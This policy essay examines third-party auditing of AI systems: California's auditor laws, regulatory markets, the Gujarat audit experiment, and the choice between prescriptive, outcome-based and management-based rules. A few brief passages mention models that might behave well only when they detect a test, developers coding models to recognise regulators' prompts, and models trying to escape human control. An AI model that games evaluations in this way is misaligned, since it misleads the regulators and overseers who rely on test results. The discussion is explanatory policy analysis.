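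Companies also worry about trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious people and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The company therefore shows evaluators more than it shows the public. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This should help with a weakness of the October review, whose reviewers agreed their terms before the new arrangement.

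But better access for auditors doesn't by itself give the public better evidence, as the redactions in November showed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, writes in a personal capacity that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra also warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

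Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and senior managers, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a redacted version. That would let someone with authority act on the evidence, but it wouldn't help outside scientists test the methods. If the evidence is ambiguous, a company could also show it to a second independent team, which could publish whether it agreed with the first without revealing the evidence.

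Expertise may be harder to find than money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August funding update, but few people can both test an advanced model and judge a company's explanation of the results. The November study covered one question and took about 27 weeks of one person's work. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four areas: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. A study of that size in each area would take roughly 110 weeks of work per company, so yearly audits of ten companies would need about two dozen specialists.

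That number seems achievable, though each area would probably take more work than METR's single question did. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology or security. A rush to meet demand could lower the quality of audits, and a poorly qualified auditor with excellent access may still give false assurance. Who pays the auditors also matters, as it does in New York's hiring audits.

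Finally, results go out of date quickly. The October review covered Anthropic's models as of July, and METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, four weeks before the review came out. The tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Training can also teach a model to do well on a familiar test without making it behave well elsewhere, and Cotra raises this problem about the alignment benchmarks companies report.

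An auditor can partly address this by stating the conditions under which a finding holds. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They also propose yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, new checks after each major release, and continuous monitoring of how models behave in use. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October rested mainly on the limited abilities of the July models, so under the automatic-lapse rule it would lapse as soon as Anthropic had a substantially more capable model.

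## California's auditor register and the question of who pays the auditor

California has two new laws about the people who audit AI systems, but neither requires companies to be audited. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires certain AI auditors to register with the same agency from 2029. Under both laws, the company under review chooses and pays its auditor, as in Illinois and New York City. A field experiment with polluting factories in India gives good evidence of how that arrangement can fail and how to fix it.

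### What the two laws do

An independent verification organization is an auditor that the agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. Applicants must submit the tests and methods they propose to use. A recognised organization may charge the companies it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization that misrepresents its work or lets its cybersecurity lapse.

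The law does not reserve any work for these organizations, so the designation is essentially a mark of quality. It also states that nobody has to hire one or have an audit to develop or use AI in California. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements", but the requirements apply to auditors.

AB 1405 is stricter but covers a narrow field. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an auditor who checked the controls a developer uses to do so would probably have to register, but a biologist who tested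 whether a model helps people make a virus, without considering any legal duty, probably wouldn't.

Registering is fairly easy and requires no exam. The auditor pays a fee, lists any certifications, describes its services in up to 500 words, and submits its standard procedure with the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency must state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but auditors must print their registration number on all their advertising, and customers could easily mistake the number for an endorsement.

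The rules on audit reports are better. An auditor must list anything within the scope of the audit that it didn't assess, and any material gaps in its access or evidence. It gives this report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, but in Illinois the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The California agency may investigate complaints about auditors, remove offenders from the register after giving them a chance to fix the problem, and refer cases to the attorney general, but AB 1405 sets no fines.

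California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that several earlier bills included compulsory audits, but that none had become law with that requirement intact by July 2026. Industry groups had objected that there were no settled standards for AI audits or for auditors' conduct. But few firms will train auditors if nobody has to hire them. Regulating auditors first, through a register, could help break this deadlock by removing one of the objections to a later mandate.

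### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 began as a much bolder bill. The March 2025 version would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers, and would have given developers of certified systems a defence against almost any claim for injury or property damage.

| Version | Who would approve the private reviewers | Effect of a review in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A certificate defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
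| Agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took due care, until someone produces contrary evidence |
| January 2026 | A new state commission on AI standards | No special protection |
| Final, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) illustrates the original defence with a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the first version of the bill, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, because neither meant to kill anyone. The certifier might lose its approval, but that wouldn't compensate the family.

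Under the April compromise, only the developer would have had protection. The family would have needed evidence that the developer had been careless, such as internal test results. Under the final law, the developer can show the court its audit, and the family can argue that the audit was poor or missed the fault.

That may not change much. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, pointed out that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed a good safety standard. The wording could also help the injured person, because it makes the existence of an audit relevant however well the system did. A developer that commissioned an audit and ignored its warnings could be worse off in court than one that never commissioned an audit. Some employers in New York seem to have withheld bias audits for a similar reason.

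Dropping the shield therefore gave developers less reason to get a voluntary audit. The main remaining reason is to earn the trust of customers and government buyers. But the shield would also have made lenient certificates more attractive, because a developer has little reason to pay for a demanding certificate if every certificate gives the same protection in court. The committee warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for business. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

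The bill also lost some useful parts. Until the summer of 2026, it would have created a commission to write standards for AI systems, with a minimum tier for legal compliance and an advanced tier for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, transport, finance and everything else. The final law has no commission or tiers. The agency must instead identify existing standards with the help of working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

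### Auditors who go to work for the company

AB 1405 originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*, 2025). A later version also barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

The final law lets an auditor take a job at a chatbot company the day after she finishes checking its child-safety controls, as long as she didn't seek, negotiate or accept the job while she was working on the audit. The original bill would have made her wait a year. The final rule will be hard to enforce, because a manager can hint at a job without making an offer.

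The final law still bars people who leave a company from joining its audit for 12 months, but only if they had material responsibility for what is being audited or took a material part in it. An engineer who left the company's safety-testing team in January could not audit those tests until the following January, while someone who left its payroll department could join the audit at once. An auditor also may not evaluate a system or control that it designed or ran for the company.

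The narrower rule is defensible because few people can audit an advanced AI system, many of them have worked for AI companies, and a long ban on going back might keep good engineers out of auditing altogether. But the prospect of a much better paid job gives auditors a good reason to write a gentle report. A ban that covered only lead auditors would deal with most of that danger and affect very few people. The agency could try this without a new law, because it can add professional standards on independence. However, licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules automatically count as meeting AB 1405's independence standards, and on a plain reading that would exempt them from any tougher standard the agency added.

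*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests other ways to handle the problem. Reviewers could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, people who had recently left the industry could be kept off the boards of reviewing bodies, and a statute could cap the proportion of staff with an industry background. These measures are meant to limit the consequences of recruiting from the industry, which reviewers will need to do.

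### Regulatory markets

SB 813 draws on a more ambitious idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed in more detail in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their starting point is that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date, while industry bodies have the skill but nobody elected them to decide, for instance, how much discrimination a hiring tool may cause.

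Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, and each develops its own way to reach that outcome. One might analyse data from every car and order changes to the software, while another might rely on track tests and inspections. Every car company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The government checks the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many accidents.

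Competition is supposed to make regulation cheaper and more inventive without weakening it. Private regulators would compete on price and convenience, but each would have to achieve the required outcome to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark argue that the profits would attract engineers and investors who would never join a government department. A regulator could also work in many countries, and each country could set its own outcomes and license only the regulators it trusted.

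California has adopted only part of this. The state will vet reviewers, but it doesn't set an outcome they must achieve or require companies to hire them. Without a required outcome, it can judge a reviewer's staff and methods but has no direct way to tell whether they make AI safer.

The scheme depends on the government's ability to measure results. Suppose the limit for driverless cars is two injury crashes per million miles, and a lax regulator's clients average four. Over ten million miles they would have about 40 crashes when the limit allows 20, which is too large a gap to blame on bad luck. The government could withdraw the regulator's licence within months.

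Suppose the required outcome is that nobody uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. A strict regulator's clients and a lax regulator's clients might all go ten years without an attack. The government would see two perfect records, and the lax regulator would be cheaper. Hadfield and Clark use this example and propose that a panel of experts judge whether each regulator's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model can't help someone make such a weapon. That may be the best available approach, but the panel would be judging methods because it couldn't observe results, and one reason for creating the market was that governments have difficulty judging methods.

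### Choosing the most lenient reviewer

When results are hard to measure, a company that can choose its reviewer has a reason to choose a lenient one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the market for AI reviews to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold securities paid agencies to rate them. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

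California and Illinois both ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose an auditor charges $600,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for five years. Its fee for the first audit is the same whatever it finds, but the auditor knows without being told that a harsh report could cost it the other four years' fees, or $2.4 million.

To guard against this danger, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence, backed by government spot checks. They also suggest limiting each regulator's market share so that none becomes too large for the government to close. *Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market mathematically to examine how the government should pay the regulators. Rewarding them only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies learn how closely each regulator looks and adjust, which leaves regulators little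 reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Like Hadfield and Clark's proposal, this requires someone to check the regulators' work.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system and left the rest under the existing one.

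The new system made four changes:

1. Factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned them at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of money from the factory.
3. Independent engineers went back to some factories, also chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

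The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical factory from the middle of the ranking to about the cleanest 42%. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

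Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more honestly at the factories under the new one. This suggests that the main problem was the incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent auditors. That matters for California because a register mainly keeps bad auditors out.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because most of them were introduced at the same time. The back-checks were probably important. If engineers repeat a random fifth of all readings and an auditor falsifies ten, the chance that the engineers repeat at least one of the falsified readings is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. So a regulator can deter a good deal of cheating without redoing most of the work.

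### What the American laws leave out

The Illinois and California laws contain almost none of what made the new system in Gujarat different.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies have an audit? | Yes | Yes, the largest developers | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Random assignment | The developer | The company |
| Who pays? | A central pool | Usually the developer | The company |
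| Does anyone routinely repeat part of the audit? | Yes | No | No |
| Do auditors earn more for accuracy? | Yes, in the second year | No | No |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI that resembles the one in Gujarat, though they also draw on other models, such as the board that oversees American company auditors and an international agreement on garment workers' safety. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, much as drug companies have helped fund the FDA's reviews since 1992. A separate administrator would assign and pay the reviewers. A company could object to a reviewer that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Another body would inspect a sample of finished reviews, and a reviewer whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense.

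This proposal has not been tried, and two of the organizations that employ its authors, the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, work in evaluation themselves. But at least one company that would have to pay supports the idea. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't have to depend on any one developer.

Among AI audits, New York's bias audits look like the best candidates for this approach. The city has many employers and a fair number of auditors. The law also specifies the statistic, so a second auditor with the same data could recalculate an impact ratio in an afternoon. The city could start by repeating a random tenth of the published audits. Accurate ratios might change employers' behavior less than accurate smoke readings changed factories' behavior, though, because a factory over the limit risked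 punishment and New York sets no minimum ratio.

Audits of the largest developers are harder to arrange this way. Only a few organizations can do the work, and some have ties to particular developers, so a random draw might have only two or three candidates. A second team can rerun a sample of tests on a model, but it can't easily check an auditor's opinion that a company's managers take safety seriously. Each extra team also gives attackers another way in. Illinois could still choose the auditor itself from a short list, or at least require developers to change auditors every few years, so that an auditor risks less in future fees by being honest.

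### When the government should do the audit itself

A state could avoid the problem of lenient private auditors by using public auditors instead. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare how nine industries, including nuclear power and the life sciences, divide auditing between public and private bodies. They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved when the risks are high, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify.

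Advanced AI meets all three conditions, but not for every kind of audit. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms would audit management and security and run tests that only require sending a model questions and reading the answers. Other industries already have many private auditors who do similar work.

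Under this division, Illinois is right to use private auditors for most of what its law covers, since they mainly check whether a company followed its own plan. California's designated organizations are a more doubtful case because SB 813 expects them to assess the risks of AI models, and Stein and colleagues want public bodies involved in that work for the most dangerous models.

Brundage and colleagues lean further towards private auditors. They argue that governments would struggle to keep up with such fast and complex work, and that leaving most audits to private bodies stops any one institution from having too much power over AI. They still want the government to accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, because private audits could otherwise become "compliance theater".

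Under both positions, private auditors would do a lot of the work and public bodies would supervise all of it. The main disagreement is about capacity. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. Governments would have to recruit them from the small group of experts that AI companies also want, usually on lower pay. A smaller public team could still do back-checks, repeating a random sample of the private auditors' most important tests. It would need legal access to the models, which neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 provides.

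## The argument over prescriptive, outcome-based and management-based rules

An audit is only as useful as the rule it checks compliance with, no matter who pays the auditor. Legislators have three main options: a prescriptive rule sets a method, an outcome-based rule sets a result, and a management-based rule requires the company to run its own process for managing the risk. Regulators of food, cars and buildings faced this choice long before anyone regulated AI, and their record is the best evidence available. It gives some support to management-based rules for general-purpose models, but less for narrower uses of AI, where results are usually measurable.

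### The case for each kind

A good prescriptive rule is clear to the company and easy to check. Suppose a law requires chatbots to give details of a crisis line whenever a user asks how to harm themselves. An inspector can type in a hundred such requests in a morning and count how many replies include the details. A small firm can comply without a risk department, and a large one can't excuse a bad reply by pointing to its procedures. Writing the detail into the rule once also spares thousands of firms from working it out separately, and the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's economic analysis favours precise rules in roughly those circumstances.

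Many politicians want firm limits of this kind for AI. The US senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer have called for "guardrails", and others have proposed banning uses such as facial recognition. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue against making such limits the main strategy. They argue that a hiring model barred from using race as an input may still learn to discriminate through applicants' postcodes, and that the ban could stop the developer from checking whether it does. But they accept prescriptive rules for narrow, well-understood dangers, and give the crisis line as an example.

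Outcome-based rules directly require the result the public wants. A company can meet a limit on crashes with better sensors, more cautious software or lower speeds, and the government doesn't have to rewrite the law when someone invents another way. Hadfield and Clark apply this argument to AI in their proposal for regulatory markets. The weakness of outcome-based rules is that someone has to measure the result accurately, at a bearable cost, and before too much harm has happened.

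Supporters of management-based rules argue that developers usually know far more than officials about how their systems might fail. Coglianese and Crum compare fixed limits to a guardrail, which protects one stretch of road and needs no attention once it is up. They compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which allows movement but works only while someone holds it. Under management-based rules, a company would have to describe what its AI is for, list the ways it could fail, test for them, and keep monitoring the system after release.

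They suggest that such a rule might have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her consistently. They think an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is possible, but the reviewer could also have approved the plan unchanged.

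*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar argument for California's SB 53. Governments risk locking in ineffective policies if they legislate early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The verification is less developed so far, since California doesn't require outside audits, and the report calls for the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

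### Coglianese and Lazer's conditions

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, worked out when each kind of rule is likely to succeed. They divide a company's activity into planning, acting and producing results. Management-based rules intervene in the planning, prescriptive rules in the acting, and outcome-based rules in the results. The choice depends on how costly it is for the government to measure results, and on how much companies differ from each other and change over time. In outline:

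- Prescribe methods when companies work in similar ways, their technology is stable, and officials know a good method.
- Set outcomes when officials can cheaply measure results, or something closely tied to them.
- Require management processes when neither condition holds.

If companies are alike and their results are easy to measure, an outcome-based rule usually costs less, because each company can pick the cheapest method.

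Meat processing is one of their examples of the third condition. Microbes are invisible, laboratory results can arrive after the meat has left the plant, and products range from raw beef to meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore began requiring each plant to identify the points where it could control contamination and set a limit at each one, such as a minimum oven temperature for a cooked product. The plant must monitor these points, correct the process when a reading falls outside the limit, and keep records.

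### Which uses of AI meet the third condition?

Coglianese and Crum think no regulator could write one method to suit all AI systems, or measure every result that matters. The systems differ in design, training data and purpose, and they change quickly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain a list of more than 1,000 risks from AI.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues add in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that experts haven't agreed on the metrics. For example, several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict mathematically, so a law that only demanded "fair" predictions would leave companies to choose among them. They also warn that the more concrete a rule becomes, the more it exposes such conflicts. This is partly an argument against management-based rules, because vague duties let legislators leave such choices to others.

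But AI isn't a single industry, and Coglianese and Lazer suggest applying their test to the parts of a problem separately. This gives different answers for different uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Can officials measure the result? | Is there a good method that suits most systems? | Main rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted braking in a car | Yes, on a test track | Not needed | Outcome-based |
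| Program that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays | Largely, against labelled X-rays | For the test, yes | Outcome-based, with a prescribed test |
| Driverless taxis | Yes for common crashes, slowly for deaths | No | Outcome-based after launch, management-based before |
| Chatbot's reply to a request about self-harm | Yes | Yes | Prescriptive |
| General-purpose model across all its uses | Only in part | No | Management-based |
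| Frontier model's catastrophic risks | No | No | Management-based |

The braking example comes from Coglianese and Crum, who accept that narrow tools can face ordinary performance tests. That exception covers most of the medical devices and many of the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, because these are narrow tools whose results someone could count, even if counting takes time.

Some behaviors of general-purpose models can be measured too. Researchers already test how often models guess when they lack the information to answer. A regulator could cap that rate for models that give medical or legal information, and rely on companies' own processes for risks that are harder to measure.

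The third condition fits catastrophic risks best, but those risks also expose the theory's main weakness. Coglianese and Lazer concede that where officials can't measure results or identify a good method, they may also struggle to say what good management is. If nobody can tell whether a developer's safeguards would stop a weapons attack, an inspector will find it hard to judge the plan behind them.

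### When a plan becomes paperwork

The meat rule shows how this can go wrong. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth, just under 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations in 44 of them, and 42 of those plants had incomplete hazard analyses. The figures overstate the problem if the department picked plants it already suspected, but that alone is unlikely to account for a failure rate of 94%.

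The department had inspectors in every plant, but they had learned to inspect carcasses by sight and smell. They could check whether staff followed a plan but not whether the plan had overlooked a bacterium. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all their plants' plans. The FDA visited each seafood processor once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line the agency had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the records.

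A plant's operator also gains little by recording a hazard that no inspector would notice, especially if fixing it is expensive. Management-based rules are meant to draw on what companies know, but the hazards that only the company knows about are the easiest to hide. An AI developer that discovers an obscure way around its own safeguards has the same reason not to record it.

Still, the meat rule may have worked. Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60% after it took effect, depending on the product, and illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These comparisons don't control for other changes, though Coglianese and Crum cite later research that also links the rule to fewer illnesses. Sloppy plans may be better than none, but the department also tested meat against limits for Salmonella, so the improvement isn't evidence that plans alone work. Catastrophic AI risks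 have no measure comparable to Salmonella counts for checking whether the plans are working.

A law can demand less of a company that stands to gain from fixing its own faults. Suppose a retailer's chatbot sometimes invents a refund policy. Once the retailer knows, it will probably fix the fault to avoid angry customers, so a law that only required it to look for such faults might be enough. Massachusetts took this approach with toxic chemicals. It required factories to plan how to use less, but didn't require them to follow the plan.

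Coglianese and Lazer argue that if a fix is costly and mainly protects people outside the company, the government must enforce both the planning and the follow-through. If it can't judge the planning, companies will tend to write the plan that costs them least. Illinois is exposed to this problem because its auditors don't have to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on research into disasters to argue that organisations often carry out risk management as an end in itself. They count much current AI auditing and documentation among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and propose instead examining the whole organisation around a system, including its deadlines and incentives. This is sensible advice for a company, but would be hard to turn into a rule that an inspector could enforce.

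### Volkswagen and the known test

Outcome-based rules can fail when a company learns to pass the test without achieving the result. American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit, and officials measured them in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

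Road tests, rather than a better laboratory test, exposed Volkswagen's deception over diesel emissions. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens polluted far more than the limit. The researchers published their results in 2014, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. The EU later added road tests to its approval process.

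The emissions limit that Volkswagen evaded was reasonable, but it was enforced with a fixed test that the company could see in advance. Many AI tests have the same weakness, because developers know the format and sometimes the actual questions. A dishonest developer could write code that recognises a regulator's prompts, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. Training may also teach a model to behave well only when it detects a test, without the developer intending or knowing it.

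The AI equivalent of portable equipment would be checking a random sample of what a system does in real use, with suitable privacy protection. This would work well for common failures, such as a hiring tool that garbles certain CVs, but would do little for very rare ones, which might not turn up in the sample.

A proxy can also mislead people who mean well. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had been worried about bias, but they used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill each patient was. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately it predicted costs wouldn't have revealed the problem.

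Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show why a company might rationally comply with a proxy, such as a documentation requirement, without fully achieving the rule's aim. In the model, a vendor must give buyers a minimum amount of documentation and separately decides how much to spend on reducing harm. It provides only the minimum, since more would cost money and make its failures easier to prove. It reduces harm only as far as the risk of a penalty makes worthwhile. Buyers who can't easily switch to another vendor have little reason to monitor the system, which lowers the risk of a penalty.

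In the worked example, a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. When switching vendors is hard and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces this to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights lowers it to zero. The vendor fully meets the documentation requirement in every case, so a regulator who looked only at the documents would see no difference.

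The numbers are invented, and with these values the audits would reach zero even if switching stayed hard. The model also assumes that the vendor can't weaken the independent audits. Volkswagen did weaken the official test, so the result is best read as a reason to give auditors access that the company can't influence.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand's building regulators, unlike Volkswagen's regulators, identified the right thing to measure but couldn't measure it in time. In the early 1990s, the country replaced many detailed building requirements with a performance-based code. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and cladding had to last at least 15 years, but builders could decide how to achieve this.

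Many of them built houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves and untreated pine frames. Water got in around windows and joints, couldn't drain away, and rotted the frames. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

A council inspector or private certifier who approved a new house couldn't observe whether it would stay dry for 15 years. They had to predict this from drawings and site visits, so applying the outcome-based rule required judgement, often about unfamiliar materials. By the time the leaks appeared, many of the building companies had closed, and owners and councils bore much of the cost. Liability does little to encourage care in a company that expects to close before anyone sues.

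The case doesn't simply support a return to prescribed methods, because these would have prevented the damage only if officials had prescribed the right ones. The code came with official "acceptable solutions", detailed designs that inspectors had to accept, and in the late 1990s these allowed untreated timber. Some builders followed them and still built frames that rotted.

AI systems with slow or hidden failures raise the same difficulty. An employer may not know for two years whether a screening tool picked good staff, and by then the start-up that sold it may have closed. The employer never finds out about good applicants whom the tool rejected. A regulator could look for earlier signs of failure, for example by having a small random group of rejected applicants interviewed every month. It could also require vendors to carry insurance that stays in force if they close.

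### American banks and model risk

American bank supervisors took a management-based approach to models for fifteen years and recently loosened it substantially. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. Before 2008, many of these models underestimated how likely investments were to fail together.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. They expected banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers, but set no maximum error rate. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough influence to get a model changed.

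SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still expects challengers to be independent enough to stay objective. But the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its staff. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, describes this as a more flexible approach to independence. A bank with an urgent business need may even use a model before validating it, provided the bank takes extra care.

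The new text also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against breaches of the law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still applies to other kinds of AI. Suppose a bank uses a conventional model to score loan applicants and an AI agent to read their bank statements and recommend a decision. The guidance describes how to compare the scoring model's predicted defaults with actual ones. But the bank must use its general risk practices to work out suitable controls for the agent, whose mistakes are harder to foresee.

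The agencies say they revised the guidance because of their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They also want practices to fit each bank's size and risks, and expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes. Protiviti (2026), another consultancy, gives the exclusion some support by arguing that the risks of generative and agentic AI go beyond what either the old or the new guidance can deal with.

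The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the main criticism, arguing that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't suit language models but wrong not to replace it. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and a framework built around individual models doesn't assign responsibility for the result. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) stresses that banks must still manage these risks. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) is less concerned, because examiners already have some tools they can use.

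The agencies' stated reason for the exclusion was that the technology is changing fast. That is a good reason not to prescribe methods, but in Coglianese and Lazer's framework it is also a reason to require a management process. The agencies could have asked banks to name a person responsible for each agent, list the ways it might fail and have someone independent test it, without specifying how to do these things.

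Supervisors have since filled part of the gap. In September, a group representing the state agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The OCC (2026) has given its own examiners a framework that covers human oversight, testing and independent challenge for what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes agents.

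The consequences for a bank that gives poor answers are less certain. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to be stricter about AI in finance than the agencies have been. Without enforcement, a management-based approach relies on banks' own interest in avoiding losses, which wasn't enough in 2008.

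### Combining the three

Most working systems mix the three kinds of rule. American meat plants must follow their own safety plans and also have their meat tested for bacteria. The tests can reveal that a plan isn't working, but they cover only some of the meat, so the plans are needed to protect the rest. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles combines a safety goal with driving tests and checks on company management.

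Adding an outcome-based test raises the question of who is responsible for the outcome. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Salmonella limits exceeded the Department of Agriculture's powers, partly because they counted contamination that was already on the meat when it reached the plant. AI products can also inherit faults from a supplier. If a small firm builds a legal-advice service on another company's model and the service invents court cases, the fault may lie in the model, in the firm's instructions to it, or in both. A law that sets a maximum error rate should specify who is responsible for each part of the system.

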